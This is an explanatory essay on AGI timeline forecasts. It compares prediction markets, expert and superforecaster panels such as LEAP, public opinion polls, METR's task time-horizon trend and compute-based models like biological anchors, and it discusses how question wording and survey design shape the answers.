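The earliest figure is the least certain. *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), an article on the business news site TechBullion, puts the 2020 median at about 50 years away. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament, recorded both medians on the day the tournament closed, a month before ChatGPT launched.

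| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

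The forecast date for general AI moved earlier by about ten years between late 2022 and early 2025, then later by three years during 2025. By October 2026 it had moved most of the way back to the early 2025 forecast.

Part of the move to later dates requires no loss of confidence in AI. In February 2025 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If no such system had appeared by October 2026, a forecaster who held exactly those views would have to drop the 25% assigned to earlier dates. The new median would be the point where the old curve reached 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5%, which falls around 2033 or 2034. Waiting alone could therefore make the median three or four years later. The actual median in October 2026 was November 2030, well before 2033, so forecasters had become more optimistic about the pace of progress.

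When a Manifold user set up the market mentioned above, the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. By the time that day had passed, the median had moved to 17 October 2027. A year later it was slightly earlier, in September 2027, and forecasters still put more than a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed. Those forecasts could still be right, because under the original rules the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the winning system, even if the judges decide later. But some of them may simply be old.

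### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Metaculus users can argue in the comments, but they don't have to read one another's reasons. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants an incentive to do so. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered forecasting questions about catastrophic risks and related topics, including several about AI. They worked in teams through four stages of deliberation and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's accuracy.

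One question asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass the two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many subjects, solve the APPS problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. These criteria are close to those of Metaculus's harder question, but with the Atari game in place of the model car. Another question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. Hadshar gives the medians at the end of the tournament.

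| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

After four months of debate, the two groups' forecasts were still 14 years apart. They disagreed on most subjects in the tournament, and most of all on AI. The samples were small, though, with at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answering either question, and as few as 12 experts answering the one about Bostrom.

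In the teams' written summaries, people with early dates projected forward from the language models of the previous year or two, while people with late dates pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Some of them also thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough beyond deep learning. Each side knew the other's arguments, so ignorance of them can't explain much of the gap. The two sides disagreed over how much weight to give recent progress against the longer history.

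The summaries also give direct evidence that the forecasting methods are not independent. Teams cited the Metaculus date, the AI Impacts survey and Ajeya Cotra's projections as reasons for their own forecasts.

A follow-up survey over the next few months defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a change just as profound. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. Both figures are lower than the same groups' forecasts for Bostrom's verdict by 2050, even though the date is twenty years later and ChatGPT had come out by the time many people answered.

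### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to send its members new questions every month until 2028. At launch, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. About half the computer scientists were professors, mostly at leading universities. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

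Sixty superforecasters, who earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as do about 1,400 members of the public. Many of the public participants had been unusually engaged in earlier research, so the institute reweights their answers to match the US population. It then compares each group's median answer.

Response rates are much higher than in the surveys of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public replied in the second round. About 80% of the experts replied, compared with 10–17% for the AI Impacts surveys since 2022. But the institute chose whom to invite, so the high response rate doesn't make the panel representative of any wider group.

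The panel is also a partial check on the worry that surveys miss the staff of leading AI companies. Across the first three rounds, the institute made 408 comparisons between its four kinds of expert and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Industry staff did not systematically expect faster progress than economists. But each group had only about 60 to 120 people, so the tests could miss moderate differences, and twenty employees can't represent the leading companies.

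Forecasts differ far more between individual experts than between kinds of expert. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the spread in experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

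LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can separate changes of mind from changes in who replied. In its first round and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among panelists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Of these panelists, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

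### Asking panelists to predict the panel

In LEAP's first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match at that time. The average expert said 23% for the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days and weeks. The institute reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would come closest to reality, which is a different quantity.

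A share of the votes is not a probability, as the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out. Take a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This is her best answer here because the score depended on the squared error. If it had depended on the absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%. Her actual belief is 23%, which differs from both answers.

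It is just as hard to infer a person's belief from their answer. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance of happening and that the panel will recognise it, or may think that the panelists will choose more or less at random whatever happens.

Few respondents probably worked through this, since the question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenarios. One superforecaster later said he had misread it. titotal concludes that nobody can tell which question the panelists thought they were answering.

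The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", but that it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and see who predicted them well. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the error did not overturn them. To fix the design, titotal suggests asking people directly what they believe and then adding a second question that can be scored.

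Another critic objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes, so panelists who expected much less had no scenario that described their view. A co-author of the report, not speaking officially for the institute, replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

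### LEAP's forecast for AGI

In the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI itself, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by the standards of 2025. The system must outperform that professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In a footnote to its post, the institute describes the event more loosely, as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

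The experts' date of 2050 comes from this round and assumes that most LEAP panelists agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of that agreement, but the median superforecaster's date was 2047.

This question also concerns the panel's verdict, but it asks for a probability instead of a share of the votes, so it avoids the worst of the earlier confusion. The answer still isn't quite the chance of AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the panel will judge correctly nine times out of ten, whether or not AGI exists. If p is the chance of AGI, an answer of 80% means:

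0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.8

so p is 87.5%. Agreement would probably also come some time after the system went on sale, which would make the dates later than those for AGI itself. And since the institute plans its monthly rounds only until 2028, somebody would have to keep the panel going for decades before anyone could score the forecast.

LEAP's expert date is about twenty years later than the Metaculus date for general AI. Different definitions could explain much of that gap. A system could pass four tests in a laboratory long before a system on sale to the public outperformed strong professionals in every office occupation. The groups may also disagree about the pace of progress, but these two questions can't show by how much.

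Participants in the same round also forecast when AI would complete software tasks from a benchmark by the evaluation organisation METR that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. So the experts expect AI to do a full day's programming fairly reliably about twenty years before it does nearly all office work better than most professionals. People who expect AGI soon after such a milestone disagree with the panel mainly about the length of that gap.

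The superforecasters' dates are more surprising. In 2022 they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts, and under a definition that looks harder to meet. This reversal is hard to explain without a large change in how superforecasters see AI, although the panels had different members, so it doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds.

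LEAP also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary of the round mentions the question but gives no results. The answers would help interpret the 20% chance that the panel never agrees, which could reflect doubts about the technology, expectations of regulation or war, or doubts about the panel.

### Whether skill on short questions carries over

Superforecasters developed their skill, or at least demonstrated it, by answering many questions that resolved within months or a few years, so they could see their mistakes and correct them. Nobody has had that feedback on AGI, and there are no past AGIs from which to estimate a base rate.

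The record of long-range forecasts is tiny. Metaculus scores yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In one count of 1,710 resolved questions, only eight had forecasts from five years before they resolved, and on those the crowd scored 0.278, slightly worse than always saying 50%. This result is no evidence of long-range skill, though eight questions are far too few to rule it out.

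AI also seems to be hard for crowds to forecast. By Metaculus's own record, its community at one point averaged a score of 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on those about AI, barely better than always saying 50%. Some of that gap may be because the AI questions were harder. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts did.

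Superforecasters' reputation comes from geopolitics, so it is weak evidence that they can predict a date in the 2040s. Averaging many of their forecasts doesn't remove a bias they share, as Metaculus acknowledges. This doesn't make them worse guides to AGI than researchers, who have no record on the question either, and thinking in probabilities and revising them often should help with any forecast.

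### Thin markets and disputed outcomes

Prediction markets combine forecasts through a price instead of an average. On Manifold, people bet a play currency called mana, and the price of a bet shows the traders' collective probability for the event. Anyone who spots a wrong price can in principle profit by correcting it, but few people may bother, especially on a question that could stay open for decades.

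Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of Metaculus's harder question. In April 2026 it had about 23 traders and an expected year of 2036, while the Metaculus median in March was September 2032. Some of the difference arises because Manifold's "expected" year is a mean, and a small chance of a very late date pulls a mean later than a median. With so few traders, one person's bet can also move the result.

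A larger crowd doesn't guarantee a stable date. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, about 1,100 traders have bet on when an AI will be able to pass a demanding Turing test. The market's expected year moved from 2034 in spring 2025 to 2046 in May 2026. LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI over much of the same period, so developments in AI don't easily explain the twelve-year delay. The change may reflect how the market works, or doubts about whether anyone will run the test.

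Vague rules create a different problem, because traders must predict how someone will interpret them as well as what AI will be able to do. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 was to resolve "yes" only if "industry experts" agreed, and one would-be trader refused to bet because he considered such experts biased. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* defines AGI as the ability to understand, learn and apply intelligence to a wide variety of problems, much like a human being. A moderator had to edit its description in November 2025, and traders put the chance at 15% in May 2026. The outcome of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends entirely on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and its 76% estimate came from about seven traders.

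Metaculus has more careful procedures, but people can still disagree about how a question should be resolved. Its administrators can declare a question ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, or annul it when its wording doesn't cover what happened. In both cases, nobody receives a score. This is a particular risk for AGI questions, because a company may announce that it has met the conditions while outsiders dispute the test. Forecasters who expect such a dispute have little to gain from working out the date carefully.

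## What the general public expects

Most of the forecasters so far follow AI for work or out of interest. Pollsters have also asked ordinary adults, mainly in the United States, when machines will match people. In polls from 2017 and 2018, the public expected this decades earlier than AI researchers did. But in 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about one specific software milestone, members of the public gave a later date than the experts.

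### Polls that asked for a date

Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey of American attitudes to the technology. Its chapter on timing, the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, defines HLMI in yet another way, as machines that perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". In 2018, 2,000 Americans estimated the probability that such machines would exist by certain dates. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe then fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, as the AI Impacts team does, which gave a 50% chance by 2026. For AI researchers in the 2016 survey, the equivalent date was 2061.

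Part of this 35-year gap probably comes from the definitions, since the researchers were dating the much stricter AI Impacts version of HLMI. Zhang and Dafoe doubted this explanation because, they say, Americans in a July 2017 pilot gave similar answers under the researchers' definition. But the wording they quote describes computers that operate "with the intelligence of an average human being", which is no stricter than the definition in their main survey. The pilot's median answer was a 44% chance by 2027. Americans therefore gave early dates under two fairly easy definitions, and nobody knows what they would have said under the stricter one.

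The answer format can't explain the gap either. AI researchers give later dates when asked for probabilities at fixed horizons than when asked for years, so asking the public for years might have produced an even earlier date. A bigger worry is that people who have no idea when AGI will arrive may answer about 50% for the first horizon they see, however near it is, and the curve then turns their uncertainty into an early date. The 2026 result is two years before the earliest year in the questionnaire.

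The shortest public timelines come from the Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks American opinion about AI and the possibility of sentient machines. Between May and July 2023, it questioned 1,099 US adults, a sample balanced to match the census, in a one-off supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). Respondents wrote in how many years it would take for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence to emerge. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others, according to the institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*.

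The team left all three terms undefined to record what people understood by them. The order of the answers suggests that many understood them differently from researchers. If the public expects AGI three years before human-level AI, it must take "general intelligence" to mean something weaker than human ability, perhaps a chatbot that can talk about anything. It also expects human-level AI and superintelligence in the same year, so it may see little difference between the two. We can therefore learn little from the two-year figure about AGI as researchers define it.

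The medians are earlier partly because *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the research paper on the AIMS surveys, leaves out people who answered "never" but counts those who thought the event had already happened. BroBible, relaying a report in *New Scientist*, put the share who believed that AGI already existed at 30%.

Suppose that out of every 100 people, 30 say AGI already exists, 10 say it will never arrive, and 60 name a future date. If the published median excludes the 10 and counts the 30 as answers of zero years, it is the midpoint of 90 answers and falls between the 15th and 16th earliest of the 60 future dates. Three-quarters of the people who named a future date therefore expected AGI later than the published median.

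Americans seemed to expect human-level AI later when pollsters offered them periods to choose from. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationally representative US poll by the research firm Public First, which asked when an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", was "likely to be first developed that is as smart as a human". In May 2024, 55% chose a period up to the end of the 2030s. That figure seems to include the 28% who thought such an AI had already been developed, which would leave about 27% who expected it between 2024 and 2039. A year earlier the total was 56%, apparently from a Public First poll of 2,052 adults.

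The two sets of polls may disagree less than their headlines suggest. The AIMS median for human-level AI excludes people who answered "never", so it means that half of the remaining respondents expected it by 2028. If a fifth of the sample answered "never", that half would be 40% of everyone. The same public could therefore have 40% expecting human-level AI by 2028 and 56% expecting it by 2039, even though the headline figure would be "five years" in one poll and "the 2030s" in the other.

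### Walsh's three groups

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, put the same question to experts and non-experts at the same time, which the national polls did not. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site for academic writing, between 20 January and 5 February 2017. He asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's older, weaker sense. The options were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 and never.

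| Chance of HLMI | Readers | AI researchers | Roboticists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2026 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2039 | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2060 | 2109 | 2118 |

The exact years come from interpolation between the options. A median of 2039 means that slightly more than half the readers chose 2040 or an earlier year. The researchers' median of 2061 falls between two options 25 years apart, so the four-year difference between them and the roboticists means very little. For the 90% question, the experts' medians fall after the last dated option, 2100. Walsh must have assumed an end date for "after 2100", but the paper doesn't give one. The main finding still holds, because interpolation can't account for a difference of more than twenty years between the readers and the experts on the 50% question.

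Before answering the question about HLMI, respondents marked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The readers marked 36.5 on average, the AI researchers 31.1 and the roboticists 29.0. People who gave earlier dates for HLMI generally marked more jobs, so the early dates seem to reflect a real expectation of fast progress.

But the readers were not a sample of the public. Walsh recruited them through an article about a computer program that had just beaten top poker players. The article also discussed a well-known study of jobs at risk from automation. Respondents were therefore interested in AI and had just read about one of its successes. *The Conversation*'s audience is also young and highly educated, with 85% holding a degree.

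Interest in AI may affect people's estimates as much as expertise does. Walsh notes that the readers' date of 2039 almost matches the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom obtained from people working in AI. The largest group in that earlier survey, 72 of 170, came from a conference on AGI. They were more willing to reply than the others and typically gave earlier dates. Like the people who had chosen to work on AGI, the readers had shown an interest in the subject, in their case by following a link about AI. The experts with much later dates came from the wider field, where most researchers build systems for particular tasks.

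The 2018 national survey found a similar pattern. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering put the chance of HLMI by 2028 at 48% on average, compared with 55% for everyone else. Their estimate was slightly more cautious, but still far closer to the general public's than to that of AI researchers.

### When the public is slower than the experts

LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks reversed the order, with a median date of 2037 from the public and 2030 from the experts.

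The same people hardly disagreed about the near future. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, when the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success were ones that take an expert 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters.

The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. If AI went from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months and kept gaining at that constant speed, it would need another 27 months to reach eight hours, getting there in early 2029. The public's date is eight years later. The experts' date of 2030 also implies some slowing, though much less.

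Some members of the public may expect progress to stall. Others probably didn't connect the two questions. Few people outside the software industry know what an eight-hour programming task involves, and those who don't may assume that a task that is hard for an expert is many years away for AI. The median answers may also come from different people, so the calculation doesn't prove that any one person was inconsistent.

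The public on this panel also expects less of AI than the experts do on a question without jargon, so technical wording can't be the whole explanation. On the ten-point scale that compares AI in 2040 with past technologies, the public averaged 7.25 and the experts 8.06. The public's average had risen by only 0.07 since the panel's first round.

AI researchers also moved their date for HLMI 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, while the share of Americans who told Public First they expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s stayed almost the same from 2023 to 2024. Some of the apparent reversal may therefore come from a change in experts' forecasts rather than the public's. LEAP can't settle this, because the institute's summary gives AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters. The public's 2037 date is a forecast for programming, and the same people might still expect "AI as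 smart as a human" before then.

### How the question shapes the answer

Concrete questions seem to make people cautious outside LEAP as well. When YouGov asked Americans what AI would do better than professionals in a decade, 12% chose child care or elder care, 16% chose therapy, and 16% chose complex ethical decisions. HLMI, in the strict sense that Grace and colleagues use, would have to outperform workers at every task, including these, so at most 12% of respondents could consistently have expected it within ten years. Yet in 2018 the median American gave the looser version a better than even chance of arriving within ten years. The phrase "human-level AI" probably makes people think of what computers already do well, while a list of jobs reminds them of the work computers don't yet do well.

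Open-ended answer options also make surveys harder to interpret. Walsh describes a 2016 survey in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 80 fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10–25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The median answer was therefore more than 25 years, which could mean 2045 or 2300. If most people chose that option in a poll of the public, the result wouldn't show whether they expected superintelligence within decades or only after centuries.

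Many pollsters don't ask for a year. Our World in Data charts the answers to a question put repeatedly to samples of about 1,000 US adults. Respondents could say that most robots were already more intelligent than humans, that robots would be able to become so "in the future", or that they never would. They could also answer "none of these" or "don't know". YouGov (2024) found that 44% of Americans thought AI was likely to become more intelligent than people "eventually". On each question, someone who expects this in 2027 would give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2300.

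People who say AI will never surpass human intelligence don't always hold that view firmly. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo, as reported in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would improve but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must have called both likely. People who rate each statement separately can agree with any that sound plausible, whereas people asked for a date have to choose one answer.

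Less obviously, the way a poll handles "don't know" answers can change its result even when nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose 40% of people expect human-level AI by 2035, 40% expect it later or never, and 20% don't know. If the pollster reports shares of everyone, the poll will show a minority expecting it by 2035. Dropping the "don't knows" will show an even split. If the pollster removes the "don't know" option and the unsure people guess an early date, the poll will show a majority.

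### What people know about AI, and who answers

Many people who say that human-level AI already exists may overestimate current systems or define intelligence differently. In its 2024 poll, Public First found that only 13% of Americans regularly used a chatbot built on a large language model. Respondents tended to think that AI was good at maths and bad at sounding sympathetic, which Dupont and colleagues call almost the opposite of the truth. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people.

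In a July poll of 1,110 US adult citizens, reported in YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), 33% said AI was better than humans at questions that need complex reasoning and 28% said it was worse. People who used AI a lot were more likely to say it was better, perhaps because they had seen what it could do, or because people who think highly of AI use it more.

The opposite pattern appears for sentience. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the AIMS survey to two groups of Americans in November and December 2024. One was a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people, and the other was 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample, but 11% believed that sentient AI already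 existed, compared with 17% of the national sample.

Using AI could affect when people expect human-level AI, because over 40% of Public First's respondents thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. For them, a chatbot that solves harder problems is no closer to human level, and regular use may even make that level seem further away. Neither study measured this effect, though, so it is a guess.

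Answers in the two AIMS samples also depended heavily on who was asked. The samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, although Prolific had matched its sample to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Differences in age, income, politics and experience of AI did not reliably explain the gaps in attitudes, so pollsters can't make a sample of internet volunteers represent the general public by adjusting for such factors. The same doubt applies to LEAP's public panel, which the institute reweights in this way, and far more strongly to Walsh's readers.

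### Worry is not a timeline

Recent polls mostly ask whether AI is dangerous or should slow down. Public First polled 2,064 US adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, and 48% wanted to pause development, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In an earlier YouGov survey of 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 British adults about human-level AI, and 50% said they would be uncomfortable with it. These results don't show when people expect such AI to arrive, because people can fear or welcome it whether they think it is near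 or distant.

The LEAP results show that people can worry about AI without expecting rapid progress. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public also expected the slowest progress in software.

Opinions about the speed of AI development are closer to a timeline, but they still aren't forecasts. YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, which is a judgement about the desirable pace. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People don't necessarily bring their forecasts forward when progress surprises them. Between Public First's 2023 and 2024 polls, the share of Americans who said AI was moving faster than they expected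 rose from 42% to 51%, while the share who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s fell by one point.

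## Projections from measured progress

Surveys, panels and polls record what people expect, while trend extrapolation starts from what AI models can do. Two people extrapolating from the same data can still get very different dates, because they must decide how fast the trend will continue and which point along it counts as AGI.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, the organisation behind the software tasks in LEAP's questions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names, take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning problems take eight hours each.

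To measure how long the tasks take, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of experience and timed more than 800 attempts. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. This excludes many attempts at the longer tasks, where only 286 of 558 succeeded. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

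P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, while h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

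The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

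The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same speed. Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon without changing the growth rate much.

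METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. GPT-5's horizon on the new set was 214 minutes. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 196 days for the whole series. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, uses the same update to put growth at roughly tenfold a year, which implies a doubling time of about 110 days. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute, which used the 80% horizon, and by Anthropic are close to four months.

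The newest values are the least certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. It evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and put it at 16 hours or more. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite contains few tasks that long, so a model can complete most of them without METR learning where its limit lies.

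### From a horizon to a date

Suppose that the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and the bar is one working year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(2,000 / 16) = log₂(125) ≈ 7

Three working years, or 6,000 hours, would take about 8.6 doublings. The dates follow from the doubling time.

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
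| Four months | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| 207 days | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |

Tripling the required task length delays the date by only five to eleven months, whereas the choice of doubling time moves it by more than two years. Requiring 80% success would add about 2.3 doublings, or seven to sixteen months, if the 80% horizon is five times shorter. Since 16 hours was a lower bound, the dates on these trends could be somewhat earlier.

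Kwa and colleagues made a similar projection in 2025 for a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work. Their central estimate was mid-2029 on the long-run trend and 2027 on the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, though they had little confidence in the 2027 figure because it rested on only seven models. The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, so it would have to double about 3.4 times to reach one month. Even at the slowest of the three speeds, that would happen by early 2028. Progress therefore seems to be more than a year ahead of the 2029 estimate, although METR changed its tasks after the 2025 projection.

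Reaching a time horizon of one or three working years is not the same as reaching AGI. Second Thoughts complained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that many readers took METR's study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, even though it provides little evidence about AGI. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model could handle a year-long programming project and still fail at an afternoon's work in another field. METR also compares AI with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, rather than with an employee who knows the codebase and the people.

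Long jobs don't always consist of long tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An office manager may rarely do anything that takes a week without interruption, but the job depends on years of knowledge about colleagues and suppliers. Completing year-long software tasks wouldn't show that an AI could do that job.

An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, but a quantity that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite. Forecasters who use the trend to predict when AGI will arrive must therefore either choose a finite horizon as good enough or assume that growth will speed up.

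### Computing power and the brain

Ajeya Cotra built her biological anchors model before anyone had measured time horizons, while she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, then asks when somebody could afford it. What a developer can afford in a given year depends on three quantities:

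effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms count as extra computation because they get the same result from less of it.

Cotra assumed that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations, which gave her one low anchor. Her high anchor was the computation done by every nervous system over the course of evolution, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations. Other anchors fell in between and started from the size of neural network that might match a brain. Their values depended heavily on how long the network would have to work before receiving feedback on its performance. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, which produced the median around 2050.

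In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI would transform the world once it could automate research, which might need less training than she had assumed, and deep learning had continued to improve with scale. Algorithms also seem to have improved faster than she expected. She had assumed the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues put the halving time for language models at about eight months. At that rate a tenfold saving takes just over two years, compared with more than eight years if the halving time is two and a half years.

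Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks in chip design and software research, so effective compute grows faster and AI can take over more tasks. He gave even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three years. If he is right, a forecast date for partial automation is also a close estimate for full automation. A later section covers the arguments over whether AI research speeds itself up this way.

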